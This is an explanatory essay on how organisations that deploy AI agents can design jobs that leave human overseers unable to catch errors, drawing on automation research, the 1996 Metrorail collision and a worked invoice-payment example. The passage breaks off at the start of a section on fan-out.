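# Automation abuse in the deployment of AI agents: how design decisions leave people unable to oversee

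## What automation abuse means and how it differs from misuse

Automation means having a machine perform a function that a person used to perform. AI agents, a recent form of automation, are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, with the result of one step shaping the next. An agent may run code, search a company's files or send messages. Organisations that deploy agents often assign people to review their work. For example, an engineer reads the code that an agent has written before customers receive it, or a clerk approves the refunds that an agent proposes.

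In research on automation, an operator is anyone who uses, supervises or must take over from an automated system. With an AI agent, the operator's job is mostly oversight, which means monitoring the agent and being able to correct, stop or overrule it. The designer is whoever decides, before the operator starts work, which functions the machine will perform and which tasks remain for people. Designers include the managers who buy a finished system and put it to work, as well as the engineers who build it.

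Oversight can fail because an operator relies on the machine too readily, or because a designer created a job that no operator could do well. In *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the operator's overreliance "misuse" and the designer's failure "abuse". In debates about AI, however, both words tend to mean malicious use, such as fraud.

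### The four categories

In this vocabulary, use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. A driver who sets cruise control on an empty motorway and cancels it when traffic thickens is using it. Such decisions are hard to predict because trust, workload and perceived risk all influence them, and people differ widely. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation* (2026), a summary of the 1997 paper, adds that in two of the studies it covered, people's attitudes to automation were unrelated to how much they relied on it.

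Misuse is overreliance. A driver follows the satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, cite a review of 158 errors that drivers made with such devices, 28% of which involved a death. (That share can hardly be a rate for ordinary driving, since wrong turns that end harmlessly seldom reach a collection of this kind.)

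Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation that would help. False alarms are a common cause, as when a household takes the battery out of a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast.

Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate functions "without due regard for the consequences for human performance", as Parasuraman and Riley put it. For example, a supermarket might replace its cashiers with twelve self-service tills and leave one assistant to check ages, clear every alert and watch for theft, without trying to find out whether one person can watch twelve tills.

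Operators misuse or disuse automation while they work, whereas designers and managers abuse it through decisions they make before the operator's shift begins. An operator can misuse even a very carefully designed system, and a designer can abuse automation for years without an accident. One event can also involve both misuse and abuse. If a shoplifter walks past the assistant, the assistant may have trusted the tills too much, and the manager may have made that almost inevitable.

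### From a design decision to an operator's mistake

The 1997 paper on abuse argues that designers often automate to remove human error, but can introduce errors of their own when they design the automation. Its aviation example is the weight-on-wheels sensor. Devices such as thrust reversers help an aircraft stop on the runway but would be dangerous in flight, so a designer can have the automation block the pilot's command until a sensor in the landing gear registers the aircraft's weight. This protects everyone from a pilot who acts too early. But if the sensor fails during a real landing, the automation blocks a pilot who is acting correctly, at the moment when the pilot most needs the device. In that case, whoever assumed that the sensor would always be right made the error, not anyone in the cockpit.

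The idea predates 1997. Slides from GSAW (2013), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, credit it to the psychologist James Reason in 1990, who listed designers, maintenance staff and supervisors among the people to whom error moved. According to a slide from a computing talk, USENIX's *ACME*, design errors are also harder to detect and fix. This may be because a designer's error is present in every aircraft of the type and has no effect until the sensor fails, while a pilot's slip happens once, in one aircraft, often beside a colleague who can catch it.

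Managers who distrust their operators' judgement can also use automation to control them. If they forbid operators to leave the automatic mode, the machine's settings replace a supervisor's orders. Parasuraman and Riley's example is from the Washington metro, and the official investigation covers it in far more detail.

On the snowy night of 6 January 1996, Metrorail train T-111 ran through Shady Grove station in Maryland and struck an empty standing train about 470 feet beyond it. The operator died, and the two passengers were unhurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) traces the collision largely to a decision managers had made seven weeks earlier. For most of the system's twenty years, controllers had let operators drive by hand in bad weather. In mid-November 1995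 an unusual number of trains developed flat spots on their wheels, and some evidence linked most of these to manual driving. Engineers began to plan tests of the cause on 17 November, but managers did not wait for the results. That same day controllers received a notice banning manual driving in bad weather except in an emergency, and three days later a memorandum cancelled the weekly manual sessions that kept operators in practice.

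The managers had tried all-automatic running in bad weather only in what one of them called a "limited, undocumented type of thing". The safety office had no part in the change. Trains overran station platforms 14 times in the 17 days before the ban, 9 times on the first day after it, and 85 times in December. Other factors may have contributed to the rise. The investigators found no sign that Metrorail officials had noticed it. The managers wanted the ban to reduce wheel flats, but the fleet had 92 in the six weeks after it, compared with 82 in the six weeks before.

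That night, the train operator saw that something was wrong. His train had overrun the previous station by one car, and because that car was outside the station limits, the train did not receive its instruction to stay below 59 miles per hour. The system defaulted to 75, the highest speed. He radioed the reading twice, and a controller acknowledged it. The controller later told investigators that he had not felt this was the kind of emergency in which he could overrule the policy and "put my job on the line". A second controller said that he had asked several times that evening for permission to let operators drive by hand, and that the superintendent had refused each time. The superintendent did not recall any such requests but said that he would have refused them.

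Neither the operator nor the controllers knew that the brakes could not stop the train in the distance available on slippery rails. The signalling was designed for trains that slow by at least 1.65 miles per hour each second, but the specification for the unit that controls wheel slide allowed 0.88 when grip was poor. This mismatch had probably existed for most of the system's life, and manual driving in bad weather had masked it. The NTSB attributed the probable cause to Metrorail's management and board, who had also failed to enforce a rule against parking spare trains on the arrival track. The investigators wrote that operators and controllers should at the very least have been a backup to the automatic system, but instead "were essentially removed from the process".

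The managers had some reason to distrust manual driving. The investigators acknowledged that human operators had caused most Metrorail accidents since the system opened, and the only earlier fatal accident, which killed three passengers in 1982, involved a train under manual control. But the managers could learn nothing from that record about the arrangement they were introducing, in which the automatic system drove through snow and the person aboard had to ensure safety with almost no freedom to act.

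The ban settled what the automatic system would do and left that person with the remaining work: watching a display, minding the doors and calling in anomalies. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that abuse tends to turn operators' roles into "by-products of the automation", as happened here. The result can be called a leftover role, made up of tasks that people have only because the designer could not or did not automate them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Such tasks may not fit together, or suit a human being at all. Parasuraman and Riley recommend defining the operator's role from human responsibilities and capabilities instead.

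Abuse helps produce the two operator failures. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation* reports flight-simulator experiments by Parasuraman and his colleagues in which people detected over 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored by hand. They detected far fewer when automation did the monitoring and they had other work to do, but nearly all of them when watching the automation was their only task. The designer decides how much other work the operator has. A designer who reduces someone to a monitor and then fills the spare time with other duties creates the conditions for misuse.

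Disuse can begin with an alarm threshold. Suppose that a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and that a detector catches 99% of faults and wrongly sounds on 1% of healthy cases. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 healthy cases. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

This detector is excellent by the usual measures, yet an operator who ignores its alarms will be right about ten times in eleven. The numbers are only illustrative, but Parasuraman and Riley identify this neglect of the base rate, or how often the condition itself occurs, as a frequent source of the false alarms that lead operators to stop responding to them.

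The order in which a display presents information may shift people between misuse and disuse of automation. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), describes experiments in which students saw about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, they saw a computer's verdict before they answered. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the computer was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, which the researchers interpreted as more misuse than disuse. In other studies, students answered first, saw the verdict afterwards, and then chose whether a reward should depend on their own answers or the computer's. Of those who had learnt that the computer was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own. The order of presentation may not account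 for the whole reversal, because the two results come from separate studies with different measures, but it is the designer's decision and operators have to work with it.

### A working test for abuse

"Due regard" is vague enough that almost any designer can claim to have shown it. The argument above leads to three questions that an outsider could answer from a deployer's records.

1. Did the designer automate the function because a machine could do it, or could do it cheaply, without first working out what job would remain for people?
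2. Does safety still depend on a person noticing a fault, judging an action or taking over?
3. Did anyone establish that a person in that position can do this?

Automation abuse occurs when an organization automates a task and still relies on people to catch failures, without testing whether they can. Metrorail did this in the winter of 1995. Managers extended automatic driving to reduce wheel wear, but people still had to intervene when a train defaulted to 75 miles per hour, and nobody had tested whether they were able to intervene or would dare to.

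The first question matters least. Saving money is an ordinary reason to automate, and the designer of a weight-on-wheels lockout has a good safety motive. Yet when the sensor fails, the pilot still has to stop the aircraft and the design has taken away the means to do it. A "yes" to the first question is therefore best treated as a reason to look harder at the other two, and a good motive does not excuse the design if the answer to the third is "no".

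Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle refund requests because it costs less than staff, and has one clerk approve every refund above £100. If the clerk is the only barrier against fraudulent claims, safety, here meaning protection from that loss, relies on a person. Whether the deployment is abuse then depends on whether the company knows that the clerk can do the job. It could have tested this by adding invented false claims to the queue, at the normal pace of work, and counting how many the clerk caught. If the clerk caught nearly all of them, the deployment is not abuse, even though the company chose the agent to save money. If the company never checked, the deployment is abuse even if no fraudulent refund has been paid yet.

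The test does not require a person to be in charge. Suppose the company decides against using a clerk, has a program refuse any refund above £100, and accepts the losses below that sum. The answer to the second question is now "no", so the deployment is not abuse. It may still be a bad deployment, for example if the program has a bug or the company has underestimated the fraud. Those are faults of engineering or of judgement about risk, and the company would fix them by changing the program or the limit, since there is no operator whose working conditions it could improve.

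Automatic emergency braking in cars is an existing example. It engages only at the last possible moment, less than about 0.8 seconds before a collision in one case that Abbink gives in his part of the debate among de Winter and colleagues. It covers situations beyond human control, and its designers do not count on the driver to check its decision. If it brakes hard for a shadow, the car is unsafe, but the designers have not given the driver an impossible task.

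On this point the test is more permissive than *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which regards an active operator with real authority as a net benefit to safety even where full automation could perform a function better, because only a human can hold responsibility for the system's safety. Someone should certainly answer for the outcome, but it does not follow that a human check improves the outcome, and Metrorail's accident record before 1996 is a reason to doubt that it does. A check that catches nothing takes time and may give everyone else false confidence. Removing it can be the right decision if the designer can show that the system is safe enough without it.

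Designers may believe they have removed the dependence on people when they have only stopped mentioning it. Abbink notes that the major developers of "driverless" cars had to suspend operations during the COVID-19 outbreak because their test drivers could not come to work. Answering the second question therefore requires looking at how the system runs in practice. A company may describe its agent as fully autonomous while an engineer quietly repairs its output every morning. If harm would result when the engineer missed a day, safety depends on the engineer, and the third question applies to the engineer's job as much as to the clerk's.

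### Whether the field has neglected abuse

Misuse and disuse have had much more attention than abuse since 1997, at least in research on how people rely on machines. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes flawed partnerships between people and automation in terms of misuse and disuse. Two of its examples start from what the operators did. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours and run aground, and a group of paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers.

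The US Army report goes further. Dzindolet and colleagues build their whole framework on misuse and disuse, and the word "abuse" appears only in their references, in the title of the 1997 paper. They attribute both failures to cognitive, social and motivational processes in the operator. Yet the report opens with a 1995 air crash near Cali, Colombia, in which a flight computer gave the crew a list of navigation beacons with the wrong one at the top, and the crew selected it. Someone had designed that list, but the framework covers only how a display affects the operator, not the decision behind the display. A chapter from the following year, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), also attributes the two failures to operators' choices.

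In the Delft article, by contrast, De Winter and colleagues leave abuse out of their six pitfalls of automation: loss of awareness of the situation or of the system's mode, deskilling, unbalanced workload, behavioural adaptation (people take more risk once a device protects them), misuse and disuse. They define abuse in a sentence, mention it alongside worries about lost jobs, and place all such "broader factors" beyond their scope. This exclusion is odd because Abbink then makes what is very nearly a charge of abuse, though he doesn't use the word. He blames the six pitfalls not on automation itself but on the decision to use traded control, an arrangement in which the machine drives and the human supervises and occasionally takes over.

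Recent papers on AI show a similar narrowing. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) presents the 1997 typology as a pair of opposites, disuse and misuse. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises the 1997 paper as a definition of misuse and of the conditions for complacency. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of trust between people and autonomous systems, keeps the term "abuse" but uses it for something the user does. It defines abuse as the inappropriate application of automation, such as using a quadcopter underwater, and its stated aim is that users should avoid it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) lists all four categories, with abuse in close to its original sense, and then turns to measuring reliance.

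These few works are not a full survey of the literature, and they were likely to leave abuse out because they study trust or reliance, which are things operators do. Researchers with other subjects have continued to discuss the idea under other names. Human factors specialists discuss it as function allocation, the division of work between people and machines. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) connects function allocation to the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a human task without changing the rest of the system. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, cites the 1997 paper for its definition of automation and sets minimum human factors requirements for automated systems, which puts the duty on the designer. The metro investigators reached their conclusions about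 management in 1996, before the 1997 paper came out. Writers on responsibility use the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controlled.

Researchers who study reliance have neglected the label, though the idea is still covered reasonably well elsewhere. Losing the label still causes a practical problem. A study that measures only reliance will classify the clerk's missed fraud as overreliance, which suggests training and warnings as remedies. Someone looking for abuse would ask how many refunds an hour the clerk had to approve and who set that number.

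## Deciding what the agent takes over and what work is left for people

A deployer first has to decide which parts of a job to give to the agent. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) shows how some firms now do this. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, held 66 interviews at 58 US companies and catalogued nearly 300 uses of AI. All the companies were Anthropic customers, and the researchers chose them for range rather than as a representative sample, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*. The study is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

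### How firms decide

AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026) describes some firms where managers or a central team chose what to automate and gave the result to staff. At one law firm, this produced "zombie" apps that the intended users hardly touched. Staff who knew the work better could not always act on what they knew. "The individual doesn't have the authority to change the work," a hotel operations director told the interviewers.

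Managers who decide from above what to automate depend on staff to tell them what the work involves, and staff may have good reasons to keep quiet. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), retells two of the study's cases. In one, an executive found that employees would not disclose how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. In the other, supervisors used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask staff why their efficiency had dropped. A clerk who expects such questions is unlikely to mention the twenty minutes a day she spends on checks that appear in no procedure, so a manager who lists tasks to automate will miss those checks.

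Firms seem to have planned poorly for reviewing the AI's output. Interviewees mentioned having too much output to review 49 times, more than any other obstacle. They mentioned employee resistance 43 times and the need for expert review and testing 42 times, but regulation only four times. About 19% of the deployments produced no business value, and in roughly a quarter of those, the time people spent on review cancelled out the time saved. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, similarly heard from executives that most companies are paying to give workers AI tools but have not worked out what to do next.

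When a firm did plan for its people, the plan could be to give them whatever tasks were left over. Cawley's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (2026) takes its title from a sentence about Anthropic's findings that ends "that AI can't yet accomplish". Under such a plan, the job changes whenever the model improves, and nobody needs to ask whether the remaining tasks together make a job that a person can do well.

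The most valuable uses in the study often involved reorganising roles around the AI. This is some evidence that thinking about the human job is worthwhile, though firms are also more likely to reorganise roles around the uses they expect to matter most.

### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who regards operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which covers the control of industrial plants with some examples from flight decks, identifies two ironies in this attitude. The first is that designers make errors too, as with the weight-on-wheels sensor. Bainbridge had no figures on these errors because people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. The second is that a designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves that person "to do the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", and may give little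 thought to supporting that work.

In an automated plant, the operator mostly monitors the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, takes over or calls someone more experienced. Bainbridge argued that only someone who is already running the plant by hand can do this job properly, even though it sounds easier than manual control.

People who only monitor an automated process lose the skill of controlling it by hand. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, with very few adjustments, and it settles smoothly. An inexperienced operator overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. People who only monitor also lack a picture of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture, which is made of predictions and plans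 rather than raw readings. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Because people take over when something is already wrong, they also need to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but they are probably neither.

Monitoring is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching an almost eventless display for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need alarms to detect faults. But someone must then notice when an alarm fails, and an operator whose alarms have worked for months will not be checking them. Managers can require a written log to hold the operator's attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "humanly impossible", which may be too strong, given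 how well people did in the flight simulator when watching was their only task. However, experimenters have to make faults far more frequent than they are in a well-run plant.

Her argument about checking a computer's decisions is harder to counter. If a designer can fully specify the rules for a decision, a computer will apply them faster than a person can and consider more factors at once, so nobody can check in real time that it is following the rules. The operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. And if the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the firm has little reason to prefer the operator's verdict when the operator and the computer disagree.

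This argument only partly applies to AI agents. Nobody can fully specify the rules by which an agent decides, so a person's opinion of whether a refund is reasonable may add something. But that person has no rule to check against either, and the agent may have drawn on more documents than anyone could read in a day. Taking over from an agent is often easier than taking over the processes Bainbridge worried most about, such as an aircraft in flight, because most office work can wait an hour while someone reads the file.

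Her remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops and how serious its consequences are. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where a failure develops within seconds, people are too slow and the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Where people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

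She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Control systems often hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. An agent's mistakes can also be hard to notice, since an invoice charged to the wrong account looks as tidy as one charged to the right account.

### Ways of dividing the work

The simplest policy is to automate everything possible. It requires no study of the people involved, and it can be right where safety does not depend on a person. It causes problems when the agent handles most of a function and the firm depends on a person for the rest. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts more difficult. For example, someone who answers only the customer letters the agent could not handle no longer sees ordinary letters, and so has less idea of what an ordinary complaint looks like.

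In 1951 Paul Fitts, a founder of human factors engineering, proposed that designers list a system's functions and give each one to whichever performs it better, the human or the machine. For air traffic control, Fitts and his colleagues judged people better at perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement, and machines better at working fast, applying force, repeating tasks, computing and doing many things at once. The method later became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object that people have always made such comparisons by the standards of machines, so that the human comes out as an inferior machine.

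With AI agents, the lists also go out of date. Models are now good at perceiving patterns and reasoning from examples, which were both in the human column in 1951. A deployer who reassigns each function as soon as a model outperforms the staff will leave them with the same leftover role as one who automates everything possible, only more slowly. Bainbridge objected instead that the comparison leaves out how the person and computer will work together and how the person will stay skilled and motivated.

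A designer can instead start by deciding what the person must be able to answer for, then work out what that person has to do and know to answer for it, and give the agent the rest. Parasuraman and Riley recommended something close to this. This approach takes more time, because someone has to study the work and people may keep tasks that an agent would do faster. Designers can also use it to preserve tasks out of habit, and people soon stop paying attention to pointless tasks. The extra time is easiest to justify where safety depends on the person.

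### Levels of automation

A designer who uses any of these methods still has to decide how much of a function to automate. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens offered a way to do this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four stages that roughly follow human information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the choice of decisions and actions they used a ten-level scale, which Sheridan had helped to develop in the 1970s. In paraphrase, the computer:

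1. gives no help, and the person does everything;
2. offers a complete set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts;
7. acts, then always informs the person;
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked;
9. acts, and informs the person only if it decides to;
10. decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

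A program that only sorts a doctor's test results by urgency is highly automated at the analysis stage, but stays at level 1 for the choice of treatment. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers how it would affect the human's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do, and revises the levels accordingly. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were more willing to recommend high levels for gathering and analysing information than for decisions with serious consequences.

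Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a shorter scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), defining each of its five levels by the role that the user keeps. An operator directs the agent and makes the decisions, and a collaborator shares the planning and the work with it. A consultant gives advice and preferences when the agent asks. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or wants to do something risky, and an observer can watch and press an emergency stop. (Their "operator" is narrower than the human factors term, which covers all five roles.)

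"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that a designer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user. This usefully corrects the idea that people must give up some control with each new model. But the paper's scale would put a user who receives three approval requests a day at the same level as one who receives three hundred.

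### Whether automation leaves the rest of the work unchanged

Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected this whole style of design, including the model of levels and stages, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). In their view, it rests on the substitution myth, the idea that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the work that remains. They argued that automation creates new tasks and gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often ones nobody anticipated. They thought designers should focus less on who does what and more on how people and machines will work together.

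Hollnagel and Dekker describe a good example from a 1996 study by Richard Cook and Woods of patient monitors in heart surgery. Before each operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label every channel, zero the sensors, assign channels to a window and display that window. Without this routine, the anaesthetic team could not have followed rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, though they had to rebuild it every time. A designer who listed the operating theatre's functions before the monitor was introduced could not have allocated this work to anyone, because the monitor created it.

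The objection is a convincing warning about prediction, but somebody still has to decide whether an agent may send a payment without asking, and a level is a clear way to record that decision. Levels also give some indication of how people will perform. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A deployer can reasonably treat an allocation of work as a first draft, then correct it after watching people work under it.

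### The job that people get

Software development is one example of how agents can change people's work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company, where by August 2026 employees' agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff increasingly did what the researchers call "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to see what they are doing. Meta-work took up 29% of infrastructure staff's time, the highest share of any group.

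Hochstein's (2026) blog post on the study, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, treats this as a case of automation changing people's work rather than reducing it. Employees wrote specifications for groups of agents, gave agents performance reviews, built an agent to sort other agents' requests, and had one agent review another's output. Dekker and Woods would expect this, since none of these tasks is just a part of the old programming job that the agent could not do.

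Some of it is also a response to the fact that people can't read everything their agents produce. The researchers estimated how long an employee would need to read a week's output from their own agents at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The engineering figure corresponds to about 6.4 million words and far exceeds the 168 hours in a week. The estimate does not prove that oversight is failing, because much of an agent's output is intermediate working that nobody needs to read. But a firm cannot claim that its engineers read everything their agents write, so it has to specify what they look at instead.

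Agents also interrupt people, and one engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Hochstein observes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business, but managers may still conclude from that figure that people are the problem and that agents should ask less often. An engineer who answers quickly to keep an agent working may approve something harmful, when letting it wait might have done little harm.

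Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the agents it uses. It surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people in depth. Some still worried about losing technical competence or becoming less able to supervise the AI. Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to question 1,250 professionals, including people in other occupations, and 48% saw their role moving towards managing and overseeing AI, according to HackerNoon.

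In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) examine what such a role is like for someone who used to do the work. They ran workshops with four groups of three people, all experienced at grading in psychology or computer science. An AI system had already graded two exercises with 41 student answers each. The participants had 20 minutes to check its work, just under 15 seconds per answer, and were told that university regulations required a human check.

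Most participants started grading the answers themselves, reading each one, deciding on a mark and comparing it with the AI's. They found that they could not finish and that the AI had saved them no work. "You still had to read everything," one said. Participants reported feeling useless, bored, tired or frustrated. Bainbridge had described the same problem in control rooms, citing a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload.

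The layout of the task was partly responsible. One participant knew that the job was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits" because the answers looked like an ordinary pile of exams. Another blamed a lack of information about the system, which made it hard to think about the system at all. After reflecting, the groups preferred to check only a selection of answers, such as those with full or zero marks. One participant had set out to find students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better time than the rest of the group.

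Two groups left out the accept-or-reject decision for each test when they designed their own interfaces, because it encouraged people to regrade everything. One participant wanted to begin where the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". Faas and colleagues sorted the requests into four needs: understanding one's role, understanding the AI, contributing something meaningful, and contact with other people and with the AI. They combined these needs with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve considerations for designers.

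Short sessions with twelve people cannot show how the job would feel after a year. The workshops also studied what overseers want, not how many errors they catch, and the two can conflict. For example, some participants wanted a friendly, humanlike AI colleague, which the researchers warn may increase bias. An AI's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to where its errors are. The finding that participants fell back on regrading is more persuasive, because it appeared in all four groups and has an obvious cause: they had a new responsibility but only the methods and materials of the old job.

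### An agent that pays invoices

Paying suppliers is a plausible job for an agent. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports that accounts payable is one of the functions whose output rose at Anthropic. Suppose a company has one clerk who handles 300 supplier invoices a week and prepares a list from which a finance manager releases the payments. The company gives an agent every task the agent can do and has it send the clerk an approval prompt (a request for permission) before each payment. The table divides the work into eight functions and marks the role left to the clerk.

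| Function | Before the agent | With the agent | After a redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the invoice | Clerk | Agent | Agent |
| Match it to an order and a delivery | Clerk | Agent | Agent; a separate program blocks mismatches |
| Settle a mismatch with the supplier | Clerk | Agent; clerk takes the cases it abandons (leftover) | Clerk, with the agent's summary |
| Notice duplicates and oddities | Clerk, while entering and matching | Nobody by name; the manager assumes the clerk does it (leftover) | Program for duplicates; clerk for new suppliers and unusual sums |
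| Confirm a supplier's new bank details | Clerk, by telephone | Agent, from an email; clerk approves (leftover) | Clerk, by telephone; agent cannot edit the record |
| Choose the payment date | Clerk | Agent | Agent, within agreed terms |
| Release the payment | Finance manager | Clerk, one prompt at a time (leftover) | Program for small matched payments; finance manager for the rest |
| Correct a wrong payment | Clerk | Clerk, who has never handled the invoice (leftover) | Clerk, with the agent's full record and power to halt payments |

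The fourth row is the easiest to miss because nobody had ever given the clerk the task of noticing oddities. The clerk noticed them because someone who types in a supplier's invoices every month will stop at one that looks wrong. Once the agent does the typing, the clerk no longer notices them, although the manager may still rely on the clerk to do so.

Suppose a fraudster, posing as a supplier, emails the company a new account number. Before the company had the agent, the clerk would have called the supplier on the phone number already on file. Now the agent reads the email, updates the record and sends the clerk a prompt with the supplier's name, a correct invoice and a matching order. The clerk is formally in charge of the payment but has almost no chance of stopping the fraud, because everything the clerk can see is in order.

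The redesign starts with the decisions the company needs a person to answer for, which here are mainly whom it pays and how it treats suppliers in a dispute. The clerk goes back to phoning the supplier, even though the agent could process the email faster, because the call uses a route that the fraudster probably does not control. The clerk also handles disputes from the beginning instead of taking over after the agent has sent three unhelpful emails. The clerk no longer faces a stack of 300 approvals, with the temptation either to redo the agent's work, as the graders did, or to click through without checking.

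The company had put every payment at level 5 of the ten levels, where the system acts if a person approves, whether the sum was £12 or £120,000. The redesign puts small payments that match an order and go to an unchanged account at level 7, where the system pays and then reports. Larger payments are at level 4, where the agent recommends and the finance manager decides. Changes of bank details are at level 1.

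No person checks the small payments in advance, so the company has to estimate how much it will lose on them and set the limit accordingly. It also has to justify leaving the telephone call to a clerk. If a bank's own check of account names caught more fraud than the clerk did, the company would have a good case for automating that step as well.

The redesigned job saves fewer hours than the original plan, and it still relies on the clerk to recognise a suspicious new supplier. The company would have to test whether the clerk can do this. The table is also only a forecast. A month later the clerk may be spending every morning on work it doesn't list, such as explaining to suppliers why the agent has asked them for the same delivery note twice. The company will discover this only if someone sits with the clerk and watches, and it should then redraw the table.

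## Checking that the oversight work fits the time and attention available

Once a company has decided what its agents will do and what people will review, it can check on paper whether the review fits into the working day. The calculation needs three numbers:

review time needed per hour = number of agents × requests per agent per hour × time for one real review

Suppose an engineer supervises four coding agents. Each asks for a permission or a decision 30 times an hour, and the engineer needs 45 seconds to read a request, see what it would change and decide. In every hour the agents need

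4 × 30 × 45 seconds = 5,400 seconds = 90 minutes

of review. An engineer who insists on 45 seconds will answer 80 requests an hour, and the agents will stand idle while they wait for the rest. An engineer who answers all 120 has 30 seconds for each and no time for anything else. Managers notice idle agents, but a log of hurried approvals looks the same as a log of careful ones, so the reviews will probably get shorter.

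Four agents is not an extreme number. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and the most each person had run at once on their own machine ranged from three to eight. One, who ran five or six, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

A company can get the number of requests from its logs, but it needs to measure separately how long a real review takes. Logs record how long people spent, and if they were rushing, the average will make almost any workload appear to fit. A better method is to give a competent person a sample of requests with no queue, ask for a reason for each decision, and time the work. Reading speed sets a lower limit on review time. At 238 words a minute, an average for adults, a person can read about 180 words in 45 seconds.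 Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words for a single task given to Claude, which would take more than 13 minutes to read.

The engineer also can't spend all 60 minutes reviewing. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, which is 42 minutes of each hour. Each agent in the example needs 22.5 minutes, so the engineer can comfortably supervise one, but two would take 45 minutes and exceed the limit. Any programming the engineer still does also counts toward the 42 minutes.

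### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have a name for the number of robots that one person can operate at once: fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), proposed that

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

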